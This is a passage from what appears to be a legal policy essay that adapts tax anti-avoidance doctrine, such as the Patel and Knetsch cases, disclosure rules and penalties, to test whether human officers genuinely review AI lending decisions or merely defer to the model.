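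An actuary was supposed to calculate the premiums from the risks, but he changed them on request. In December 2012 Dr. Patel's assistant emailed to ask "what the max is that we can pay into the captive" (an insurer owned by its customers). In 2014 she asked why the premiums had fallen, since Dr. Patel had expected closer to $1.2 million. In 2015 Magellan began insuring another of Dr. Patel's companies. Jones remarked that it was odd for a customer to want to maximize his own expense.

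Dr. Patel said that he distrusted commercial insurance, yet his businesses kept buying it, often for risks his own insurers also covered. They paid between about $68,000 and $106,000 a year for commercial coverage, and just over $4.5 million in total to his own insurers during the same years. He also said that a malpractice incident was one of his reasons for forming an insurer, but he never moved his malpractice coverage to either of his insurers.

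Some of these facts would prove little alone. A late business plan can still give the true reason, and a cautious owner might keep some commercial coverage while a new insurer becomes established. Together they are persuasive because someone who mainly wanted insurance would be unlikely to have behaved this way.

### The same signs in a lender's files

A regulator could look for similar evidence at a lender whose officers sign the model's refusals. Say the lender switches the model on in March and writes its review procedure in June, after a lawyer mentions the delegation limit. The lender promises "independent judgment" in the procedure, but nobody has asked how long this takes or what the officers need to see. The procedure then resembles Magellan's business plan. But a late procedure is not always suspicious, since a lender that discovers its officers are only skimming applications ought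 to write a new one. The regulator should check whether the procedure changed anything, such as the number of officers or the information on their screens.

The time allowed for each review may be more informative. If the lender expects 600 refusals a day and hires one officer for eight hours, she has 48 seconds for each. The regulator should find out how the lender arrived at that figure. Just as Dr. Patel worked back from the tax limit to a premium, a lender may work back from one salary to a review time. The resemblance would be closer if a regulation required officers to keep each file open for at least 60 seconds and the lender's logs showed file after file closing at 61.

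The lender might also cut an officer's bonus if she overrides more than 1% of the model's recommendations. A lender that pays for a second opinion and then penalizes the officer for giving one is a bit like an insurance customer who wants higher premiums. If the lender says it only wants to discourage careless overrides, it should also penalize officers who sign off on the model's mistakes, which a target that counts only overrides doesn't do.

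The counterpart to Dr. Patel's commercial insurance might be a separate team of experienced underwriters who re-examine the lender's refusals of its most profitable customers. Such a team would suggest that the lender knows what a real review involves and does not expect one from the officer who signs. It would be weaker evidence than the insurance was in *Patel*, though, because a lender can have good reasons to spend more time on larger loans.

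### Why efficiency answers most purpose tests

All this evidence bears on why the lender designed the human step as it did. If the legal test is instead why the lender adopted the whole arrangement, the lender will say that the model is cheaper and faster than its officers, which will usually be true. The arrangement would easily pass an American-style test, because cutting costs is a substantial purpose. It might even pass a Canadian-style test, because the lender could show that it uses the same model in places with no delegation limit, so avoiding the limit can hardly have been a main purpose of buying it.

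American tax law avoids this problem by not counting tax savings. Dr. Patel could not defend his insurers by saying they saved him money, because the savings were in tax. A drafter could try the same approach with AI and disregard whatever the lender saves by not having a person decide.

But this saving is much harder to isolate than a tax saving, which an accountant can calculate. A model that summarizes files for Lender A's officers and one that lets Lender B's officers stop reading them both save time, and an accountant would record both as lower staff costs. Lender B could also say that the model makes fewer mistakes than its staff, a reason that is unrelated to wages and may well be true.

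Canadian law suggests a better target for the purpose test, because it applies the test to each transaction in a series. Advisor.ca's *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* quotes a Supreme Court of Canada ruling that one avoidance transaction may be enough to deny the tax benefit of a whole series, and says the ruling will probably remain a guide after the 2024 amendments. A regulator could likewise ask only why the lender added the officer, whatever its reasons for using the model. Efficiency doesn't explain paying an officer who almost never changes a result.

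### A step added to comply

The lender has a good answer to this narrower question. It added the officer because the law requires one. Many firms install fire doors only because a building code requires them, and nobody thinks that makes the doors a sham.

The main difference from tax is that a delegation limit requires the lender to have a human decide, so wanting to satisfy the limit can't by itself count against the lender. No law required Dr. Patel to set up an insurance company, so doing it for the tax benefit counted against him.

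Lender A and Lender B could have identical motives. Both may have hired officers only because of the limit, and both may plan to let them go if the legislature repeals it. A test of why the officers are there would give the same result for both lenders, even though only Lender A's officers decide the applications.

A more precise question is whether the lender wanted a person to decide or only wanted to be able to say that a person had decided. In principle, this separates compliance from pretense. Sometimes a document will show which it was, such as an email saying "we just need a name on the letter". But the lender's officers may not do what it wanted, and then the test gives the wrong result.

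A firm can intend a human to decide and still not get a human decision. The British employers who sincerely believed their recruitment tools were advisory would pass a test of purpose, even where managers hardly looked at candidates with low scores.

A firm that adds a human step only to avoid the limit can also get a human decision by accident. Lender C, for example, might hire a retired bank manager to sign whatever the model produces, and say so in an email. But she might turn out to be conscientious, read every file and reverse one refusal in ten.

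The American rule requires a good purpose as well as a real effect. If an AI law did the same, Lender C would break it even though its applicants get the human decision the law is meant to guarantee. If the law applied only to firms with a bad purpose, as the Canadian, European and Australian rules do in their different ways, the honest employers would not be covered, even though their good faith would not help the candidates they rejected.

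### Signs that count twice

A defender of purpose tests can reply that these tests need not depend on anyone's private thoughts. If judges infer purpose from objective signs, as in Australia, most of those signs are already evidence of effects.

*Patel* supports this reply. Jones relied on the excessive premiums and the continued commercial insurance to show that the transactions hadn't meaningfully changed the Patels' economic position. The opinion also cites these facts as evidence that they had no substantial purpose apart from tax.

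Canada's 2024 amendments combine purpose and effect in the same way. They list three signs that a transaction significantly lacks economic substance, any of which may be enough:

- The taxpayer's chances of profit and loss stayed practically the same, for example because the money went round in a circle.
- The expected tax benefit was worth more than the expected return apart from tax.
- The entire purpose, or almost the entire purpose, was to obtain the tax benefit.

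Under the Canadian rule, a court considers purpose both when it identifies an avoidance transaction and when it assesses economic substance. A significant lack of economic substance "tends to indicate" that the taxpayer has abused the law.

The signs in the lender's files overlap in the same way. The 48-second allowance suggests both that the lender didn't want the officer to decide and that she couldn't. The bonus rule is evidence of what the lender wanted, and it also gives the officer a reason to agree with the model.

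The reply defends the evidence well, but it defends the purpose test less well. If the 48 seconds matter because they show whether the officer could decide, a regulator might as well ask whether she decided and ignore the lender's motives. Evidence of motive also doesn't always show whether the reviewer decided. Lender C's email, for example, is excellent evidence of why it hired the retired bank manager but very poor evidence of how she treats the files.

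Evidence of purpose has the advantage of being available early. A regulator can read a staffing plan before the lender has refused anyone, but needs a fair number of decisions to measure whether officers change any of them. This evidence is most useful when cost cannot explain what the firm did. Dr. Patel's premiums were so damaging because businesses rarely try to pay more for insurance. Short reviews are weaker evidence, since any firm that watches its costs will be tempted to keep them short. A lender that paid a contractor to hide the "disagree" button behind three menus would be harder to excuse, because it spent money to make disagreeing more difficult.

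A drafter could therefore list choices like these as evidence that the human step was empty, without making the regulator prove a motive. Lender C could still answer that evidence by pointing to the refusals its officer reversed.

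## Testing effects: did the human step change anything?

Lender C's answer is about effects, which American tax law also tests. In *Patel*, Jones treated the required change in economic position as an objective question of whether real dollars meaningfully changed hands or realistically could have. A taxpayer who fails this half of the test loses, no matter how good the purpose was.

The Patels' insurance companies paid 51% of the premiums into a pool, supposedly to share risks with other insurers, and got a substantial part of that money back in less than a year. Jones counted this circular flow against the Patels, because money that returns to where it started hasn't changed anyone's position.

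### Mr. Knetsch's annuity bonds

The classic example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Knetsch v. United States* (1960). In December 1953 Karl Knetsch, who was 60, bought ten annuity bonds from the Sam Houston Life Insurance Company for $4,004,000. The bonds would grow by 2.5% a year and pay him an income from the age of 90. He paid $4,000 and borrowed the other $4,000,000 from the insurer at 3.5%, with only the bonds as security. Borrowing at 3.5% to earn 2.5% made sense only if he could deduct the interest from his taxable income.

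He paid the first year's interest of $140,000 in advance. Five days later he borrowed back $99,000 of the $100,000 by which the bonds' value would exceed his debt at the end of their first year. He did much the same a year later. Over the two tax years in dispute he paid the insurer $294,570 and got $203,000 back as "loans", so the arrangement cost him $91,570. He hoped to save $233,297.68 in tax.

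On paper, Knetsch had bought an annuity of $90,171 a month. But he kept borrowing against the bonds until only $1,000 of value remained in them. If he had continued until he was 90, the annuity would have paid him $43 a month. The majority set aside the trial judge's finding about his motive and looked at what he had done. They found that he stood to gain nothing of substance except a tax deduction, and described the $91,570 as the insurer's fee for providing a facade.

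Justice Douglas dissented, joined by two others. He pointed out that the insurer existed, had authority to issue the bonds and made a profit on them. Someone who borrows at 5% or 6% to buy securities that pay almost nothing also loses money before tax, and Douglas doubted that courts could keep distinguishing that person from Knetsch. He would have left the problem to Congress.

One way to avoid the result in Knetsch is to make sure that a scheme earns something before tax. Taxing Times (2010), an actuaries' newsletter, notes that some courts had required only a "reasonable possibility of profit", so even a nominal profit might have been enough. Under section 7701(o)(2), which the law firm Steptoe reproduces, a taxpayer can now rely on the potential for profit only if the present value of the expected pre-tax profit is substantial in relation to the present value of the expected tax benefit.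 A scheme expected to earn $10,000 and save $1 million in tax would presumably get no credit for the $10,000. The statute gives no percentage, so a scheme expected to earn $200,000 for the same tax saving is harder to judge.

An effects test for AI would be rough, like the tax doctrines it is modeled on. *Economics and Economic Substance* quotes two tax scholars, Daniel Shaviro and David Weisbach, who describe such doctrines as "devices for roughly identifying a socially harmful set of transactions".

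### The missing baseline

The Court could calculate what Knetsch's bonds did for him because tax has a unit and a baseline. Fees, loans and deductions are all measured in money, and the baseline is the tax he would have owed if he had never bought the bonds.

The effect of a loan officer's review has no natural unit of measurement. Wrongly refusing a mortgage and wrongly granting a car loan are both mistakes, but they harm different people in different ways. A regulator can count decisions instead, but this treats large and small ones alike.

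Finding a baseline is harder. One candidate is what would have happened without the officer, which the lender can easily establish from its record of the model's recommendation. But against this baseline, an officer who studies every file and agrees with a good model has changed nothing. The other candidate is what the officer would have decided without the model. Nobody has a record of that, because she saw the recommendation before she made up her mind.

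The reference in *Patel* to what could realistically have happened suggests how to use both. A human step can be real even if it doesn't change the outcome, as long as the officer would have changed it if her judgment had differed from the model's. The regulator therefore needs to find the files where the two judgments differ.

### Two lenders with fifteen overrides each

A lender can calculate its override rate from its logs, but a regulator needs a blind re-decision to learn what officers would have decided on their own. In a blind re-decision, a qualified person decides a sample of cases without seeing the AI output. The deference rate is the share of cases in which the final decision followed the AI, out of those where the blind decision differed from the AI output.

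Suppose a regulator samples 1,000 files from each of two lenders. Officers at Lender A study the applications, while officers at Lender B accept the model's recommendations. At each lender, the officers overrode the model in 15 of the sampled files.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Files sampled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Files where the officer overrode the model | 15 | 15 |
| Override rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
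| Files where the blind officer disagreed with the model | 20 | 150 |
| Of these, files where the final decision followed the model | 5 | 135 |
| Deference rate | 25% | 90% |
| 95% Wilson interval | about 11–47% | about 84–94% |

The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that would fit a sample. Lender A's range is wide because it comes from only 20 files, but the two ranges are still far apart. The lenders have the same override rate for opposite reasons. Lender A's officers seldom disagreed with the model but usually overrode it when they did. Lender B's officers would have disagreed with the model in 150 files if they had decided alone, but they overrode it in only 15 of those.

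These figures still need a correction because officers also disagree with one another. A blind officer may reach an unusual answer that most of her colleagues would reject. If one of those colleagues originally handled the file, that colleague may have reached the model's answer independently, yet the deference rate wrongly includes the case as deference.

The regulator can allow for this by giving the disputed files to a second blind officer. Suppose the second officer agrees with the model in 60 of Lender B's 150 disputed files. This suggests that officers who had never seen the recommendations would have departed from the model in about 90 of them. Lender B's officers departed from it in only 15, so seeing the output seems to have changed 75 of those 90 decisions, or 83%.

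In general, let D be the deference rate and S the share of disputed files in which the second blind officer sides with the model. If officers follow the model regardless in a share F of these files and decide the rest for themselves, then D = F + (1 − F) × S. Solving for F gives the corrected rate:

F = (D − S) / (1 − S)

If the second officer at Lender A sides with the model in 5 of the 20 files, S is 25%, the same as D, and the corrected rate is zero. Lender B's corrected rate would also be zero if its second officer sided with the model in 135 of the 150 files, because the apparent deference would then come entirely from the first blind officer's unusual opinions.

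All this assumes that the blind officers resemble the original ones and work under similar conditions. If the blind officers spend an hour on files that the original officers finished in five minutes, some of the difference will be due to the extra time rather than the model. The regulator should also calculate the rate separately for files the model recommended refusing.

### What experiments have found

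Lender B's figures are invented, and research on real people who work with AI advice has had mixed results. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, found little sign of deference among admissions officers at a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different past data to predict admission. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73%). The officer reading each application saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Among applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the effect may well be zero.

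The result doesn't rule out some influence. The data would also fit an effect of about one percentage point, which would increase admissions by about a quarter because the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants. The officers also had recommendation letters that the models weren't given, and the university didn't use the scores as a cutoff.

The design may be more useful to a regulator than the result. A lender could run two equally accurate credit models and randomly choose which model's recommendation to show its officers on each file. If their decisions nearly always follow the recommendation they see, the officers aren't deciding much. The lender would need a second good model and many files on which the two models differ, but it wouldn't need officers who work without a recommendation or agreement about which answer is right.

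Other recent experiments measured whether people accept wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment? (2026)* compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. The study covered only people who acted on bad advice, not those who failed to notice something the system had missed.

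Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work. A lender could therefore make its officers defer more to an AI system just by requiring a written explanation only when they override it.

Many of these participants have little in common with a loan officer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent among experts doing their own kind of work. But an officer with 48 seconds for each file may behave more like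 an online worker than an expert.

Experts aren't immune either. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, discusses a 2023 experiment in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. The EDPS recommends a presumption of automation wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. (The EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss.)

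In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the two lenders, with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were volunteers who had done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants had performed. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" model that used both and favored men and Germans.

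The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very often. Even when a model clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. But the generic model did influence them. Professionals without AI favored women, while those with the generic model discriminated against women. A regulator who saw an override rate of 45% would probably conclude that people were making the decisions, and would miss the model's influence.

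Results from field studies are also mixed. Lee and colleagues describe research on a child-welfare hotline whose workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the software displayed a wrong one, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. In a randomized trial, showing judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions.

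Earlier work, such as Green's review *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, was often pessimistic about human oversight. But people don't always come to depend on a tool. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)*, Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then returned to their old habits. Because the evidence is mixed, a regulator has to measure whether officers defer to the tool at each lender rather than assume either answer.

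### Staged overrides

A lender that knows the regulator counts overrides can produce some. If Lender B told its officers to override the model in 50 more files per 1,000, picked at random, its override rate would rise from 1.5% to 6.5%. But only about seven of those 50 files would be among the 135 in which its officers had followed the model when the blind decision differed, so its deference rate would fall only from 90% to about 85%. To lower it much further, the lender would have to find the files that an independent officer would decide differently. The surest way to find them is to have an officer decide independently, which is the purpose of the law.

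The lender could also override the model only in files that hardly matter, such as loans of $300. These overrides are like the nominal profits that might once have been enough for a tax shelter to pass, and a regulator can treat them the same way, by comparing what they changed with what was at stake. Suppose Lender B's blind officers disagree with the model about loans worth $3 million, and the lender overrode the model on only $40,000 of those loans. By value, the lender followed the model in almost 99% of the disputed lending. This comparison wouldn't work for decisions without a price, such as whether a child may stay with a parent, and there the regulator would have to look at serious and minor cases separately.

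An override might also be real at first and later be reversed. For example, an officer approves a loan, and a week later a fraud model cancels it. Knetsch's payments were undone in much the same way when the money came back to him. The regulator should therefore record what the applicant finally received, after treating any steps that belong together as one.

A lender can cheat more subtly by tampering with the blind re-decision. The blind officers need the original documents, because a summary written by the lender's AI may leave out evidence that would have made them disagree with the model. Their answers would then match the model's, and the lender would look like Lender A.

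### Officers who have learned the model's answers

Officers who can't see the model's recommendations can still match them, even when nobody cheats. Suppose Lender B's officers spend three years reading the recommendations. They learn that the model tends to recommend against applicants who have changed jobs recently, and they begin to view those applicants unfavorably too. When the regulator removes the recommendations, the officers disagree with the model in 20 files instead of 150. Lender B now looks a lot like Lender A, although its officers defer to the model as much as ever, in the sense that they learned their views from it.

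*Same Performance, Hidden Bias (2026)* gives some reason to take this concern seriously. Its experiment measured how well people could tell cases apart separately from how much evidence they needed before saying yes. Without recommendations, people kept a strict standard, but recommendations pushed them toward a looser one. Experts were better at telling cases apart, but their standard shifted too. The usual measures of performance and reliance didn't reveal the shift. If it lasts after the recommendations are removed, a blind re-decision won't reveal it either.

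The best fix is to take a baseline before the lender starts using the model. If its officers would have disagreed with the model in 150 of every 1,000 files that year but in only 20 of every 1,000 three years later, the regulator can ask what changed. A lender that already uses a model can't go back, but the regulator could recruit blind officers who have never worked with it, perhaps from another lender. If many lenders buy the same model, though, few such officers will be left. A legislature could plan for this by requiring lenders to keep some officers who always work without the model.

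Growing agreement isn't always a loss. A junior officer who works beside a good senior one will also come to agree with her, and people usually call this training. The difference is that the junior can ask the senior for her reasons and may reject them. So a regulator might ask the officers to explain some of their blind decisions. An officer who can say why a recent change of job makes an applicant riskier understands the rule rather than just recognizing the pattern. This matters a great deal if the limit is meant to preserve human competence, and less if it is only meant to give each applicant a person to argue with.

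### When following the model is sensible

Lender B's best defense so far is that its model is better than its officers. If so, an officer who disagrees with the model is probably wrong, and a conscientious officer who knows this will often follow it. Research gives this defense some support. According to *Man and machine (2026)*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, Green and Chen found in 2019 that people who saw algorithmic recommendations made more accurate predictions than people who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. A test that penalizes deference could therefore push lenders toward worse decisions.

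However, this defense shows only that applicants may be better off because the officers didn't decide. A legislature that cares only about accuracy probably shouldn't require a person to make the decision. If it has required one for another reason, such as keeping power with people, a lender can't avoid the requirement by proving that the model decides well.

A person can also really decide and do it badly. *Unequal Uncertainty (2025)* describes a lender who refuses a loan that the model had recommended with some uncertainty, and warns that such overrides may fall mostly on protected groups. *Discretion in the Loop (2025)* gives the example of Kentucky judges, who were more likely to override low risk scores for Black defendants than for white ones. The judges made these decisions themselves, and the remedy is discrimination law. These examples are a reason for caution with the EDPS's definition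 of effective oversight, which requires a positive effect on outcomes. A positive effect is a sensible goal, but it doesn't settle who made the decision.

A regulator can plant errors to distinguish an officer who has reason to trust the model from one who has stopped checking it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests training overseers on cases known to be wrong, and such cases can also serve as a test. The regulator might prepare 100 files in which the model has read a debt of $4,000 as $40,000. If the officers follow the model in 90% of ordinary disputes but in only 10% of these files, they are checking its work and choosing when to rely on it. If they follow it in 90% of both, they aren't. Planted errors are especially useful for testing refusals, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. But they only test whether an officer pays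 attention, and she could catch every misread debt without having any view of her own about who deserves credit.

It would also help to know whether the officers use information that the model lacks. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which researchers gathered extra facts from the case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless. These facts helped predict the decisions of the better-performing judges but not those of the worse ones. The sample was small, but the same approach suits lending. If an officer's overrides tend to follow facts in the file that the model never received, such as a letter about a new job, she is adding something of her own.

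### Criteria that people set in advance

An effects test applied to individual files will also fail some lenders whose results people do control. Suppose a lender's board debates how much debt an applicant may have, settles on 40% of income instead of 35%, and has software refuse everyone above that level. No officer reviews the refusals, so nobody overrides the software. Yet the board's choice changed the outcome for every applicant with debt between 35% and 40% of income.

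The solution is to apply the effects test to the step where people acted. This is simple for a written rule. The regulator runs last year's applications under each alternative the board considered and counts how many outcomes change. The regulator would also have to find out who proposed the alternatives, because a board can rubber-stamp a software supplier's draft just as an officer can rubber-stamp a refusal.

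The case is harder when the board sets only a goal, such as "approve the applicants most likely to repay", and a model works out the rest. The two models in the admissions experiment had the same goal, to predict whom the university would admit, and were about equally good at it, yet they scored nearly three-quarters of the applicants differently. A regulator could count how many applicants would get a different answer if the lender replaced its model with another that met the board's goal equally well. Under the 40% rule the number would be zero, because any software that works correctly refuses the same people. Under the broad goal it might be large, and for those applicants the model made a choice that the board had left open.

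A low number would help the lender under a limit meant to keep power with people, but not under one that requires somebody to assess each applicant, because the board never looked at any of them.

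## Proof, disclosure and penalties

A regulator needs the lender's files and models to run any of these checks, and a lender with something to hide won't volunteer them. Tax authorities have the same problem, so tax law has rules on who must prove what, who may invoke a doctrine, what taxpayers must disclose and what they pay if they lose. *Patel* is a good guide to the American rules because the Tax Court had already disallowed the Patels' deductions in 2024 and only the penalties remained in dispute.

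### Who has to prove what

When the IRS penalizes an individual, it must first produce enough evidence to show that the penalty is appropriate (the burden of production). The taxpayer must then persuade the court that the IRS is wrong (the burden of proof). But if the IRS raises a new point after the taxpayer has gone to court, it must prove that point in full, including that the taxpayer has no defense.

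In the Patels' case, the IRS first claimed the higher penalty rate of 40% for 2014 and 2015 in its answers to their petitions, so Jones made the IRS prove that claim. The IRS also conceded that it had to prove the lack of economic substance. The Patels had the burden of proof on the other penalties. Who had the burden probably made little difference, since Jones found ample evidence that the arrangements lacked economic substance. Under the British GAAR, the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), has the burden of proof, as the magazine Tax Adviser notes.

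The burden of proof could matter more for AI decisions. The lender holds nearly all the evidence, which is a reason to make it prove that its officers decided. But an honest officer can't easily prove that she thought about a particular file two years ago. A drafter could split the burden roughly as American tax law does. The regulator would first have to show that the model's output reached the officers before they decided and that the deference rate in a sample of files is high. Lender B, with a rate of 90%, would then have to prove that its officers really decide, while Lender A, at 25%, would not.

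The rule about new points would carry over too. If the regulator first accuses Lender B of deference and then argues in court that its queues had refused people before any officer saw them, the regulator should have to prove the second charge itself.

An applicant who sues on her own can't sample the lender's files, so she should only have to show that the lender refused her and that software scored her. The lender would then have to produce its record of her case.

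### The supervisor's signature

Since 1998, an IRS agent's immediate supervisor has had to approve most penalties personally and in writing. Congress added this requirement to stop agents from using penalties as bargaining chips.

On May 8, 2017, an IRS agent wrote to the Patels proposing penalties for 2013, and his supervisor signed the approval form 17 days later. The Tax Court held in 2020 that the signature came too late, in a ruling reproduced in Tax Notes' *IRS Satisfied Supervisory Approval Requirements for Penalties* (2020). The IRS lost both its economic substance penalty for that year and the 40% rate. RSM's *Tax Court holds section 6662(i) is not a separate penalty* (2020) explains that the 40% is only a higher rate of the same penalty, so it can't be imposed on its own. The IRS had sought $99,157 for 2013. A 20% negligence penalty still stood, so the late signature cost the IRS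 about half of that amount.

The timing rule is now looser. According to the U.S. Tax Court's *Computer Sciences Corporation* (2025), a recent regulation lets the supervisor sign as late as the day the IRS mails its formal notice of the tax due. The IRS mailed the Patels' notice for 2013 in August, so the supervisor signed in time by that standard.

*Computer Sciences* was a dispute over how much thought must go into such a signature. The company faced a $45.6 million penalty. The supervisor had signed or initialed four documents over two months, but the company said he had never considered one of its defenses. The agent had a worksheet with instructions to skip that defense if the tax return lacked a certain disclosure form, and the company had attached a different form. The court held that none of this mattered, because the statute requires written approval and a signature is written approval.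 In earlier cases, the court had also refused to examine how deeply a supervisor had reviewed a penalty.

So tax law also has a human step, and a signature alone satisfies it. The court had some good reasons for this, since the statute mentions only written approval and a taxpayer can still contest the penalty before the IRS's appeals office and then before a judge who considers it afresh. But a supervisor who signs without reading does little to stop agents from using penalties as bargaining chips. The statute also exempts penalties that the IRS calculates automatically "through electronic means", so supervisors may have less to approve as software does more of the work.

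A regulator of AI would look foolish if it accused lenders of signing decisions without reviewing them while its own supervisors did the same. A drafter could require the supervisor to write two or three sentences on the lender's best defense before bringing a case. A court could then read those sentences without holding a trial about what the supervisor was thinking.

### Executive approval and an outside panel

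For twelve years the IRS also restricted its examiners' use of the economic substance doctrine itself. To apply it, an examiner had to consult a manager and local IRS lawyers, then get approval from an executive, the Director of Field Operations (Tax Controversy 360, *IRS Changes Position on Approval for Assertion of Codified Economic Substance Doctrine*, 2022). Taxpayers also had a chance to explain their position. On April 22, 2022, the IRS dropped the executive approval requirement and the rest of the four-step process described in The Tax Adviser's *Memo removes IRS procedural requirements for economic substance arguments*. EY (2022) reports that, according to an official, the IRS had at first wanted the approvals because the new law was unfamiliar.

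The restriction seems to have had a large effect. Hani and Tebbs count fewer than 15 court decisions applying section 7701(o) through June 2024 and attribute this partly to the approval rules. They expected many more cases after the change. Requiring an executive to approve every case keeps examiners from using a vague doctrine carelessly, but it may also leave courts with too few cases to clarify the doctrine.

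In the United Kingdom, HMRC can't issue a final notice denying a tax advantage under the GAAR until an advisory panel has given its opinion on the arrangement or an equivalent one, according to the panel's terms of reference (GAAR Advisory Panel (2018)). Three panel members consider each case, normally within 60 days of receiving all the material (ICAS, *Dirty dozen*). Under the *Finance Act 2013*, a designated HMRC officer must then consider the opinion and decide. According to HMRC's guidance, using a designated senior officer ensures consistency, and the panel provides an independent view. The officer isn't bound by the opinion, but a court must take it into account. The panel's independence is limited because HMRC appoints its members (*General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*).

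A panel would probably work better than executive approval for AI decisions in the early years, because its published opinions would help credit managers work out what a real review involves. The panel could include loan officers, a statistician and someone who has represented rejected applicants. If fifty lenders buy the same review software, one opinion could cover them all. The panel would need about two months, and the software would keep refusing people during that time, so the regulator should be able to order temporary safeguards.

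### Reporting a scheme before anyone asks

Tax authorities also require firms to report arrangements that look suspicious, whether or not they turn out to be lawful.

In the United States, a taxpayer must attach a form to the tax return for each "reportable transaction". The categories include arrangements the IRS has listed as avoidance, "transactions of interest" that it wants to know more about, and deals an adviser sold under a promise of secrecy. Advisers must also report some of these transactions.

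Britain's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes rules put the main duty on the promoter, who usually has five days from making a scheme available to tell HMRC about it. HMRC then issues a reference number, which clients put on their tax returns.

The EU directive DAC6, adopted in 2018, requires advisers and other intermediaries to report cross-border arrangements that have certain "hallmarks", such as a fee that depends on the tax saved. They must report within 30 days, and the member states share the reports. Some hallmarks count only if a tax advantage was one of the arrangement's main benefits. If professional secrecy prevents an adviser from reporting, the duty passes to another intermediary or to the taxpayer.

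An AI law could also use hallmarks, such as a vendor's fee that depends on staff hours saved, a screen on which disagreeing takes more clicks than agreeing, or software that closes a file if nobody acts. A regulator could update such a list faster than a legislature could amend a statute, but firms would challenge it. A similar challenge is under way in the United States over small insurers like Dr. Patel's. *IRS Cross-Appeals Ruling That Vacated Microcaptive Listed Transaction Rule* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a Texas judge struck down the IRS's listing of some of these arrangements as avoidance but let the agency require their disclosure as transactions of interest, and that both sides appealed.

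### Why the Patels had to disclose with their tax return

A taxpayer who loses under the economic substance doctrine owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax. The rate rises to 40% if the taxpayer didn't adequately disclose the relevant facts in the return or in a statement attached to it, according to GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 6662*.

Jones had to decide what adequate disclosure means here, which the Tax Court had never done. Jones drew on cases about other penalties and required enough detail for the IRS to make an informed choice about whether to audit the return. A taxpayer needn't recite every fact but must do more than leave a clue that would "intrigue the likes of Sherlock Holmes". The Patels had attached no statement, and their 2014 and 2015 returns didn't reveal that the money flowed back to Dr. Patel and his family, how the premiums were set, or that the insurers had joined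 a pool.

Some taxpayers had hoped they could still disclose at the start of an audit. National Law Review's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025) reads *Patel* as ruling this out. The statute supports this reading, because an amended return doesn't count as disclosure if the taxpayer files it after the IRS first contacts them about an examination.

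The IRS can audit only a small share of returns, so information about a scheme is most useful before the IRS chooses which to audit. If taxpayers could wait, they would disclose only after the IRS had picked their return, and would get the lower penalty rate without having made an audit more likely.

The rule burdens cautious firms, which can't always predict what the IRS will challenge. The *National Law Review* article suggests "protective" disclosure even of long-respected tax planning if there is a risk. If many firms take that advice, auditors will learn less from each disclosure. *Liberty Global* may lead to more disclosures. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) says the decision has immediate consequences for how companies handle disclosure.

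IRS lawyers advised that taxpayers must disclose a reportable transaction without economic substance on two separate forms to avoid the 40% penalty rate, but also that the IRS couldn't claim its notice on the subject had the force of law (Bloomberg Tax's *IRS CCA* (2022)). An AI law should avoid this uncertainty by naming one disclosure form.

### Three countries' penalties

Reasonable cause is not a defense at either American penalty rate, so even an honest taxpayer who followed a good lawyer's opinion must pay. This rule discourages people from buying an opinion just to protect themselves from penalties, but it is harsh while courts disagree about when the doctrine applies.

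Reasonable cause is a defense to other penalties, such as the one for negligence, and the Patels argued that they had relied on advisers. Jones rejected this argument for the tax attorney and the firm that managed the insurers, because a taxpayer can't reasonably rely on the advice of a "promoter", someone who helps to structure a transaction or profits from it. The attorney had collected $5,000 a year from each insurer in his pool. The Patels appealed to the Fifth Circuit (Lucero, *Eye Doctor Appeals Microcaptive Tax Payments At 5th Circ*, 2026). In May 2026 the Tax Court upheld 40% penalties against another owner of a small insurer (Bloomberg Law, *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says*, 2026).

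The British GAAR penalty is 60% of the tax advantage, though a taxpayer who gives up the advantage before HMRC refers the case to the panel can avoid it. Canada added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit in 2024. It doesn't apply if the taxpayer disclosed the transaction, or reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about a nearly identical one. Canada also gives its tax authority three more years to reassess undisclosed transactions.

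### Why the chance of a challenge matters more than the rate

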